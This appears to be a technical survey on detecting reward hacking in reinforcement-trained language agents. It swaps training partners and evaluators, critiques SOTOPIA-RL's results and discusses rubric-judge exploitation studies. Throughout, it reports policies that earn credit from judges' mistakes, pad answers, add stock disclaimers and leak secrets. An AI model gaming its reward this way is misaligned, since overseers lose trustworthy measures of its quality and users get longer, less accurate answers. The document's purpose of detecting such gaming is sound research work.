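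Adding an instruction to be concise raised the untrained model's score by 0.36 with the usual partner but lowered it by 0.31 with Llama. Because the model was untrained, overfitting in training cannot explain the reversal, which came from the change of partner alone. Anyone who swaps partners should include an untrained comparison like this one, to see how much gains change without training against either partner.

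Gong and colleagues also report a gain of 1.46 in self-play, where each model talks to a copy of itself. This isn't a retained gain as defined above, because the trained policy and the baseline faced different partners.

Human partners are usually harder to deal with than simulated ones, as Phan's comparison showed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators also pushed back less when something went wrong. The policy can therefore be expected to score somewhat lower with people even if it has exploited nothing, and the baseline has to be tested with the same people to measure the expected drop.

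### One swap at a time or a full grid

Changing one factor at a time requires fewer tests than a full grid of partners and evaluators. Yu and colleagues tested five partners with one evaluator and five evaluators with one partner, which covers 9 of the 25 possible combinations.

Only the grid can show interactions, where the effect of one swap depends on the other. Take the Ana who repeats her price of 200 without giving a reason. The training partner always gives in, and the training evaluator gives credit for holding firm whether or not there is a sale. The replacement partner walks away, and the replacement evaluator counts only the money. The gains might be:

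| | Training evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New partner | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Replacing only the evaluator leaves the gain intact, because the bicycle did sell for 200. Replacing only the partner also leaves it intact, because the training evaluator rewards firmness even when the sale is lost. A tester who ran only these two swaps would report that the full gain had survived both. The fault appears only when both change together, as they would in real use.

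The interaction is the bottom-right gain, minus the two gains with a single swap, plus the training gain. Here it is −0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = −1.5. It would be zero if the two swaps acted independently. It can also be positive, for example if the training partner thanks Ana for every long explanation and the training evaluator counts thanks as a sign of success. The gain from this depends on both of them, so either swap removes it and the second swap reduces the score no further.

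The grid requires more scoring but no extra conversations. Testing five partners takes ten sets of conversations under either design, five for the policy and five for the baseline. The grid needs 50 sets of scores instead of 18, which adds little expense with LLM judges but may be unaffordable with human raters. If the full grid is unaffordable, the most useful combination to add to the smaller design is the one that replaces both the partner and the evaluator.

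### Innocent explanations

Gains can shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with reward hacking.

| Result | Suspicion | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain shrinks with a new partner | The policy exploited the training partner | Harder partner, or one so easy that the baseline also does well | How an untrained comparison model fares with both partners |
| The gain shrinks under a new evaluator, and both models score near the top | The gain was evaluator-specific error | Score ceiling | Win rates, or harder scenarios |
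| The gain shrinks or reverses under a new evaluator, away from the ends of the scale | The gain was evaluator-specific error | Different taste: the new evaluator gives the criteria other weights | The same rubric, compared criterion by criterion |
| The gain shrinks in one combination only | The policy relied on an interaction | Noise | Confidence intervals, and a fresh run of that combination |

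Scores can hit a ceiling well below the top of the scale. SOTOPIA's believability score runs from 0 to 10, but in Yu and colleagues' experiments on hard scenarios it stayed between 8.8 and 9.0 for nearly every model, even where goal completion differed by more than two points. An evaluator whose main score varied this little would give a ratio near zero for both good and bad policies.

Differences in taste can arise from the choice of summary score alone. On Gong and colleagues' hard scenarios, Kimi, acting as judge, scored the trained policy 0.64 points above a rival training method on goal completion, but 0.006 below it on the average of all seven SOTOPIA dimensions. The tester should decide which score represents the target value before looking at any results.

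If the gain survives every swap, the policy may have improved, or the evaluators may all share an error.

### Which checkpoints to test

Target value can rise and then fall during training, as in Gao's curves, so a single test at the end may miss the peak. Yang and colleagues graded a medical model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a gold judge that cost 20 times as much per word. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, when the training judge's score had climbed to 72%. A final test would have shown a large gap between the judges, but not that stopping near step 240 would have given a better model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against small judges also reached very high training scores while their gold scores declined. Policies trained against reasoning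 judges peaked higher and lost less afterwards, so the gap between the two groups depends on which checkpoint is tested.

Choosing among many checkpoints by the replacement evaluator's scores makes that evaluator part of the optimisation, and regressional Goodhart applies. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.18, the highest-scoring one will on average look about 0.28 points better than it is. Using the same scenarios for every checkpoint makes the errors similar, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with another evaluator, or on a separate set of scenarios, and use the replacement only for the final report.

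### How many conversations

Miller gives the standard formula for the number of test items. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between a score of one model and a score of the other.

Suppose the policy is really 0.5 points better than the baseline, and scores of single conversations have a standard deviation of 2 for each model. The standard deviation is an assumption, to be replaced with an estimate from a pilot run. If the two models face different scenarios, V is 2² + 2² = 8, and n is 7.84 × 8 / 0.25, or about 250 conversations per model.

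Testing both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of scenarios needed, because some are hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 4 and about 125 scenarios are enough. With a correlation of 0.8, about 50 are enough.

These numbers are for detecting a gain. The cross-check also tests whether the gain has shrunk. This loss is the difference between two gains, and measuring it takes more data when the partner changes, because the gains then come from four separate sets of conversations. Without pairing, V is 16, and detecting a loss of 0.5 requires about 500 conversations in each set, or 2,000 in all. A change of evaluator requires far fewer, because both gains come from the same transcripts. If the difference between the two evaluators' scores of a transcript has a standard deviation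 of 1, V is 2 and about 63 conversations per model are enough.

Many published comparisons are too small for this cross-check. Gong and colleagues ran 70 conversations per model in their hard scenarios. If the standard deviation is 2 and the correlation 0.5, a test of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 0.67 or more. One of their comparison methods gained 0.23 with one partner and lost 0.03 with another, and chance could easily produce both results.

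Conversations may also not be independent of one another. The full evaluation by Gong and colleagues has 450 settings, made up of 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. If a scenario plays out much the same way with every pair, the effective sample size is closer to 90. On one reading-comprehension benchmark that Miller examined, accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. Repeated runs of one scenario also need to be averaged first rather than counted as new scenarios. Repeated scores may not be independent either. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeat judgements in one collection were stored copies of the first answer, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

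*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two safeguards that suit the cross-check. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For the cross-check, the tester would run the baseline twice and treat the second run as the trained policy. If this shows a clear gain, the procedure is faulty. The second safeguard is to set in advance how large a difference still counts as no difference. A tester might decide that a loss of up to 0.2 points counts as full retention, and claim full retention only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below 0.2. Without such a limit, a small experiment that finds no significant loss could be mistaken for evidence that the gain survived.

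## A full example: the Sotopia-RL social agents

Yu and colleagues ran most of the cross-check on their own model, SOTOPIA-RL, a 7-billion-parameter agent that plays characters in the SOTOPIA environment. They changed the partner, changed the evaluator, asked people to rate transcripts, and concluded that the model had not hacked its reward. They published scores rather than gains over the baseline, but subtracting the baseline's scores shows that the gain holds up well under new evaluators and shrinks with most new partners.

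### Rewards assigned in hindsight

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios, including a hard subset of 14, and gives each agent seven scores. Goal completion, the main score, runs from 0 to 10, as do believability and knowledge. Relationship and material benefits run from −5 to 5. Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so an agent can only lose points on them. The overall score is the unweighted mean of all seven.

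GPT-4o first played both characters in 100 training scenarios, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was then trained to imitate its turns. This cloned model is the baseline and also serves as the partner in many of the tests.

GPT-4o then went back over its finished conversations and labelled every utterance. Its prompt contained the whole dialogue, the speaker's goal and one dimension of the rubric. The instructions asked how much each utterance had contributed, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a decisive one. With the contribution rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

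reward = score of the whole conversation × contribution of the utterance.

Suppose Ana sells her bicycle and scores 8 for goal completion. The question that revealed Ben's late shifts has a contribution of 1, so its reward is 8, while a greeting with a contribution of 0 gets no reward. In a failed sale that scored 2, the same question could get a reward of at most 2. Yu and colleagues calculated rewards this way separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, then put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged them.

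Labelling utterances after the conversation ends matters because a remark's value often depends on what follows. When GPT-4o labelled utterances from the preceding dialogue alone, the trained policy scored 6.69 for goal completion on the hard scenarios, slightly below the cloned model's 6.76. With labels made in hindsight, it scored 7.81.

The policy has to choose each reply without hindsight, so Yu and colleagues trained a reward model, also a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the labels from the conversation so far and the new utterance. They then trained the policy with GRPO, using 16 candidate replies at each point. The training was single-turn, meaning that each point in a conversation was a separate exercise and the reward model scored each reply without the partner's answer.

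The policy therefore had no live partner whose reactions it could learn to exploit. It could still adapt to the way GPT-4o replied as a partner, because those replies had determined which utterances looked useful in hindsight.

GPT-4o supplied the demonstrations and reward labels for this project, and it also gave the main test scores. With GPT-4o as the partner, SOTOPIA-RL scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios and GPT-4o scored 6.97. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent must have gone beyond distillation, since an imitator could at best equal its teacher. The result does rule out pure imitation, but training also fitted the policy to GPT-4o's judgements, and a policy could overtake GPT-4o on GPT-4o's own scoring by learning what GPT-4o scores highly.

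### Five partners

The partner test ran each hard scenario with ten pairs of characters, for a total of 140 conversations per model. GPT-4o scored every conversation. Yu and colleagues also tested a goal-only variant, trained the same way but without the relationship and knowledge rewards. The table shows gains over the cloned model.

| Partner | Cloned model's goal score | Goal-only variant, gain | SOTOPIA-RL, gain | SOTOPIA-RL, gain in overall average |
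|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 6.76 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 0.66 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | −0.08 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | −0.43 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 0.07 | 0.17 | −0.11 |

SOTOPIA-RL's goal score rises with every partner, and Yu and colleagues point to this consistency. But the gain varies almost ninefold. It is largest with GPT-4o and with the cloned model, which was trained to imitate GPT-4o. With the other three partners, the gain averages 0.44.

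Differences in difficulty don't explain this well. The baseline scores about the same with GPT-4o (5.91) and DeepSeek (6.00), so it has similar room to improve with each, but training added 1.48 points with GPT-4o and 0.38 with DeepSeek. We would expect this if the policy had partly learned what works on GPT-4o. It may also be harder to make further gains with Claude and DeepSeek once an agent is reasonably competent. Testing an untrained model with all five partners would help to separate these explanations, but the partner test did not include one.

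The gain of 0.17 with Claude is too small to distinguish from zero. Yu and colleagues report two scores for SOTOPIA-RL with GPT-4o as partner, 7.17 in their main results and 7.39 in the partner test. These scores are for nominally the same setting, yet they differ by 0.22, which is more than the gain with Claude. The overall average with Claude falls from 3.35 to 3.24, while the goal-only variant reaches 3.43.

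The goal-only variant scored below the baseline with two of the partners, so its gain of 0.45 with the cloned model depended on the partner. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the goal score with all five partners. This supports Yu and colleagues' claim that rewarding several dimensions makes the result more robust.

### Five evaluators

For the evaluator test, the cloned model remained the partner and five language models scored goal completion.

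| Evaluator | Cloned model's goal score | Goal-only variant, gain | SOTOPIA-RL, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

These results are much stronger. The gains measured with GPT-4 and Claude were larger than the gain measured with GPT-4o, and the gain measured with Qwen was still 82% of GPT-4o's. Errors peculiar to GPT-4o can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement, unless the other evaluators' errors also favoured the policy.

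In the GPT-4o row, the policy's complete conversations score a point higher. During reinforcement learning, the scores came from the small reward model, which must have made mistakes that GPT-4o would not. If the policy had only exploited those mistakes, we would not expect GPT-4o's ratings to rise.

Yu and colleagues never changed the partner and the evaluator together. If the two swaps don't interact, the gain with both replaced should be the sum of the two single-swap gains, minus the gain with the original pair. With that pair, the cloned model as partner and GPT-4o as evaluator, the gain was 0.99 in one test and 1.05 in the other, an average of 1.02. The predicted gain with Claude as partner and Qwen as evaluator is therefore 0.17 + 0.86 − 1.02, or about zero. The average prediction across Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in both roles is 0.44.

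### The human ratings

Yu and colleagues also had four people from within the project rate goal completion. They randomly chose two pairs of characters from each of the 14 hard scenarios, which gave 28 conversations per model. The other speaker was usually the cloned model. The raters scored five practice conversations and resolved their disagreements, and then two of them rated each test conversation without knowing which model had played which character.

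| Model | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal-only variant | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The baseline is SOTOPIA-π, an earlier agent trained on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. SOTOPIA-RL scores 0.97 higher than the baseline when GPT-4o is the evaluator and 0.48 higher when people are, so human raters saw about half the gain that GPT-4o did.

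Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the step between the goal-only variant and SOTOPIA-RL, where GPT-4o's score rises by 0.60 but the human score rises by only 0.09. Between SOTOPIA-π and the goal-only variant, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39. Human scores were about 1.4 points lower than GPT-4o's for the first two models, but 1.9 points lower for SOTOPIA-RL. The relationship and knowledge rewards may therefore have trained the policy to do something that GPT-4o wrongly scores as progress towards the goal.

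Twenty-eight conversations are too few to establish this. With the standard deviation of 2 and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the margin of error for a gain is about ±0.74. The gain in the human ratings was 0.48, so the true gain could be anywhere from −0.26 to 1.22. That range includes both no gain and the 0.97 gain in GPT-4o's ratings. The human ratings are consistent with Yu and colleagues' conclusion, but also with a policy that had lost most of its gain.

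The two columns are also hard to compare because they don't appear to cover the same conversations. GPT-4o's three scores match, to two decimal places, those from the full test on the hard scenarios, which had 140 conversations per model, while the human scores come from 28. Part of the disagreement could therefore be due to chance in which conversations people rated. Allowing for sampling error in both columns, the shortfall of 0.49 has a margin of error of about ±0.81. GPT-4o must have scored the conversations that people rated, since Yu and colleagues report correlations between the two sets of scores. Publishing its averages for those conversations would remove this source of doubt.

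The correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and people's rise from 0.67 for SOTOPIA-π to 0.75 for the goal-only variant and 0.87 for SOTOPIA-RL. They measure how closely GPT-4o and people agree on which of a model's conversations went better, so they can't reveal a uniform bias in GPT-4o's scores. The SOTOPIA-RL correlation would be the same if GPT-4o overrated every conversation by half a point.

According to the description of the study, people also rated the cloned model's conversations, but the published results leave out that score. We therefore don't know how much human ratings rose, if at all, over this model, which is the baseline in the partner and evaluator tests. The raters only read transcripts, and Yu and colleagues list direct conversations between people and their agents as future work.

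### Leaked secrets and longer replies

Some of SOTOPIA-RL's effects appear only in scores other than the goal score. On all 90 scenarios, with the cloned model as partner, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61. On the hard scenarios, it fell from 0.00 to −0.26. These averages are small on a scale that goes down to −10, but they could include serious cases. If the agent gave away a critical secret in 6% of conversations and nothing in the rest, the average would be about −0.6.

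The leaks seem to come from combining rewards. Policies trained with the same labelling method on goal completion, relationship or knowledge alone scored between −0.03 and −0.06 for secrets on the full set. All four versions that combined just these three rewards did worse, and the three with unequal weights scored between −0.74 and −1.31. When a policy is rewarded for being forthcoming, friendly and persuasive, confiding in the other person may help with all three, though Yu and colleagues did not investigate this.

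GPT-4o gave these lower scores, so finding the problem did not require a new evaluator. The partner and evaluator tests did not reveal it because their results include only goal completion and the overall average. The loss on secrets lowers that average by 0.07 points, while the rise in knowledge from 4.56 to 6.00 raises it by 0.21. The average is also a weak independent check because three of its seven parts were used for the training reward.

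The agent's utterances also grew from 37 words to 77, and its conversations from 14 turns to almost 20. Yu and colleagues argue that this shows the policy had not collapsed into short stock phrases. They are right, but the growth could still reflect padding, which some LLM judges reward. The goal-only variant averaged 52 words, so the largest increase in length came at the same step where GPT-4o's ratings diverged from the human ratings.

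The reward model can also be used without training the policy, to pick the best of several replies from the cloned model. This raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85. Most of SOTOPIA-RL's gain therefore probably comes from replies that the cloned model would rarely write, possibly much longer ones.

Yu and colleagues did check for some other harms. With an ordinary system prompt, the estimated probability of a toxic continuation fell from 0.78 to 0.50 on a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Accuracy on questions of common-sense morality stayed at 0.86. Neither test involves another person with conflicting interests, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

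### Does the verdict hold?

SOTOPIA-RL's goal score improved in all nine combinations of partner and evaluator that Yu and colleagues tested, and the human score rose as well. The improvement was not confined to one partner or one evaluator, as it could be if it came from reward hacking in their sense. Nothing in the results suggests that training made the agent worse at reaching its goals.

Sotopia-RL also makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports, that the agent learned social skills "instead of overfitting on partner models or evaluator models". A policy can improve in general and also adapt to GPT-4o, and the drop from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude suggests that this agent did both. The claim about evaluators has better support, although the human ratings do not rule out an error that the language models share.

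The test also covers only one trained model, not the training method in general. Yu and colleagues justify equal weights for the three rewards in the main text by saying that the weights have little effect, but they report in an appendix that changing them consistently hurts performance. Goal scores on the hard scenarios range from 7.05 to 7.81, with equal weights scoring highest. If they chose the weights by these scores, some of the 1.05-point gain is luck from picking the best of several runs, and a second training run would show how much.

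### Later work in SOTOPIA

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o's hindsight labels with simulation. They removed utterances from a conversation, simulated how it would continue, and used the differences to work out each utterance's value. They also reran SOTOPIA-RL with its published code. The rerun scored 6.68 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as partner, well below the 7.17 and 7.39 that Yu and colleagues report. SAVOIR scored 7.18, which is 7.5% higher than the rerun but about the same as the lower of the original figures.

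The 6.68 seems to be the only new measurement of SOTOPIA-RL in that comparison. The results for the other three settings match numbers in the original paper, and one of them is the cloned model's result, apparently copied from the wrong row.

Feng and colleagues repeated only the partner half of the cross-check, keeping GPT-4o as the evaluator. SAVOIR scored 6.64 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its partner. Its score was 10.7% lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that performance declines as partners become more capable. Without the cloned model's scores with the same partners, it is impossible to tell whether the gain from training shrank or the Gemini models are harder partners for any model. Five human experts preferred SAVOIR to SOTOPIA-RL, but they rated how strategic its replies were, not whether it reached its goals.

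Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a single model to play every character in a conversation. GPT-5 supplied the reward, and a GPT-5 model also judged the trained agent in 100 conversations with an untrained Qwen2.5 model. The agent scored higher than SOTOPIA-RL, including on five criteria outside the reward, such as empathy and willingness to compromise. These extra criteria test whether the improvement is broader than the rubric, but they can't reveal the judge's biases. Jiang and colleagues also report reward hacking during training. A bad turn could earn credit because the conversation ended well, and training failed unless they started from good examples, withheld credit from turns that GPT-5 found unnatural or malformed, and stopped early.

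Other projects vary the partner without running the whole test. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the partner in all its main experiments and adds another experiment in which different models talk to each other in 100 SOTOPIA environments. Gong and colleagues changed the judge and the partner only in separate tests.

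The most informative retest comes from a paper on a competing method, *SocialRL*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of SOTOPIA-RL and the behaviour-cloned model. They tested both with four partners and used DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, so both the partner and the evaluator differ from the original study. The table shows SOTOPIA-RL's gains over the behaviour-cloned model. The first two columns use the 0 to 10 scale, and the last shows the gain in success rate, in percentage points, on 259 held-out scenarios built from SOTOPIA-π's data.

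| Partner | Hard scenarios | All 90 scenarios | SOTOPIA-π scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −0.06 | 0.18 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.77 | −0.38 | 2.6 |

On the hard scenarios, the gain is largest with Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which the policy was built, and there is a loss with GPT-5.5. The average over the four partners is 0.41, close to the 0.44 predicted above for a change of both partner and evaluator, but the models in both roles are different here, so the match may be a coincidence. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the loss with GPT-5.5, which is an average over five repeats whose scores varied by less than 0.4. But all the repeats used the same 14 scenarios, and on the SOTOPIA-π scenarios the gain is largest with GPT-5.5.

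This retest has its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had an interest in beating SOTOPIA-RL, and a reimplementation may be worse than the original, as the rerun for SAVOIR also suggests. They did not test their version with GPT-4o as judge and the cloned model as partner, so these numbers can't be compared with a training gain. They also list the same four partners as training opponents for their own SocialRL agents, so SocialRL's higher scores are weak evidence of how it would do with a partner it had not trained with.

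## Replacing the evaluator with another model

Yu and colleagues compared the average scores of five evaluators, which shows how much of a gain remains but not which judgements changed. When an evaluator uses a rubric, a tester can also compare its verdict on each criterion with another judge's. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When the replacement judges then compared answers without the rubric, the result reversed.

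### One criterion at a time

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO in four runs. Each of the two fields had one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge. Each training question has its own rubric of weighted criteria. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

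The replacement was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel received the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the models. On the baseline's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

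These figures don't show whether the policy goes on to learn the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore defined an exploitation rate, which covers only the criteria that the policy has just begun to get credit for. They tested a checkpoint every 25 training iterations on 300 held-out questions per field and calculated

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N).

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every criterion of every question.

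Suppose the training judge newly credits Ana with meeting three criteria in her conversation's rubric. The criteria are that she asks what Ben needs the bicycle for (weight 3), offers something besides a lower price (weight 2), and gives her price with a reason for it (weight 5). All three panel members agree that she met the first, only one agrees that she met the second, and all three reject the third because she gave no reason. The exploitation rate is 5 / (3 + 2 + 5), or 50%. The second criterion does not count as exploited because one panel member's agreement is enough to clear it, which makes the rate a conservative estimate. Both training judges and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI, so any shared leniency would lower the rate further.

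The exploitation rate under the weak judge rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

The trend in the exploitation rate matters more than its level, because a judge's ordinary errors produce a high rate even if the policy exploits nothing. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. By the panel's count, the baseline met only a little over a quarter of the criteria, so about a third of the weak judge's credits were wrong before training began. The same estimate for the strong judge is about 17%, and its exploitation rate stayed at about that level. In science, the estimate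 for the weak judge is 44%, but its rate started well above that. The policy may already have begun to exploit the judge by the first measurement, or borderline cases may be overrepresented among new credits. Answers also vary between samples, so some criteria gain credit by chance. A tester can measure that effect by sampling the same checkpoint twice and calculating the rate between the two samples.

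Training can improve a policy even when the exploitation rate is high. The panel score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell slightly to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with other questions and rubrics by running the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

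| Training judge | Before training | Best checkpoint | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Strong | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost 19% of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge lost 3%. The paper reports the first loss as 25%, but its table gives 19%.

### How the judges go wrong

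GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound requirement, such as when Ana names a price without giving a reason. In 35% it credited something the answer only implied. For example, Ana might mention commuting and get credit for asking what Ben needs the bicycle for. In the remaining 29% the answer was on the right topic but not specific enough, as when the criterion requires the bicycle's service history and Ana says it is in good shape.

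The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. The proportions also barely changed during training or between fields. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from the weaknesses of one model. If so, a better judge will make fewer errors but of the same kinds, and swapping the evaluator will fail to catch some credits that a careful person would reject.

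The panel's own accuracy is uncertain too. On about 3,200 criterion labels per field from human experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range. We can therefore trust the panel over the weak judge, but where the panel rejects a credit the strong judge gave, either could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues say that stronger judging reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The evidence for the reduction is good, but some of the exploitation that seems to remain may be error in the panel.

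### A stopping signal without a second judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubric, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and generate ten answers to each question. The same policy then gives the probability of those answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question. The gap is

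average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 37% without it, the gap is ln 0.37 − ln 0.50, or about −0.30. A gap of zero would mean that the policy answers the question the same way whether or not it sees the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

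The measure works because the policy is much better at following criteria than at guessing them. With the rubric in its instructions, even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that any checkpoint trained under the weak judge reached without the rubric. Real progress brings answers written without the rubric closer to this standard, but learning to exploit the judge's mistakes does not, because answers written to satisfy the criteria don't depend on those mistakes.

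In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did, while the training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of training. Longer answers don't seem to explain this, since answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

For the weak-judge medical runs at all three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel score by at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. The difference in quality is small, but a run that stops halfway also uses half the compute. The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because the rubric is the standard it is measured against.

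### Removing the rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the baseline's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the baseline on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without it.

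Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. They saw every pair in both orders.

| Quality | Baseline | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against errors and unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest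 rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any answer. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

These longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same question, answers that met more "contain this" criteria tended to have more false claims in total, but not a higher proportion of false claims.

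The "rubric-free" judges also had a standard, which affects how we read the reversal. They were instructed to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. A longer answer with the same error rate contains more errors, so it loses marks for correctness, and it loses more for conciseness. With other instructions, the baseline might have won by less. The experiment shows that two reasonable standards lead to different conclusions about what training did, but not which standard patients or doctors would share.

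The two methods disagreed less on HealthBench's questions. Without the rubric, the baseline won 57% of the pairs that had a clear winner under both methods. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to criteria against errors and unwanted content, which may be why its rubrics agree better with an overall comparison. But the policy's answers also grew less on those questions.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. When GPT-5.4 judged without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

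In the decomposition used earlier, an omission from the rubric is an error shared by every judge that applies that rubric. The panel's three models come from three companies, and the panel is about as strong as any available to the researchers, yet it endorsed the policy when it used the rubric and rejected the same policy when it did not. Changing only the judge therefore does not test for gaps in the rubric. The same limit applies to SOTOPIA-RL, where leaked secrets could not show up in any evaluator's goal score.

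### Why a fixed bias cannot bend the curve

In the medical run described earlier, the gold score fell after about step 240 while the training judge's score kept rising, and Yang and colleagues took this divergence as evidence of hacking. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both graded the model on unfamiliar questions, with rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. In science, the gold score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall for reward models.

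Fixed biases can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. If the training judge always adds 2 points to an answer's true quality and the gold judge always subtracts 1, the gap stays at 3 points whatever the policy does, and any change in quality moves both scores by the same amount in the same direction. When the scores move in opposite directions, at least one judge's average bias must have changed during training.

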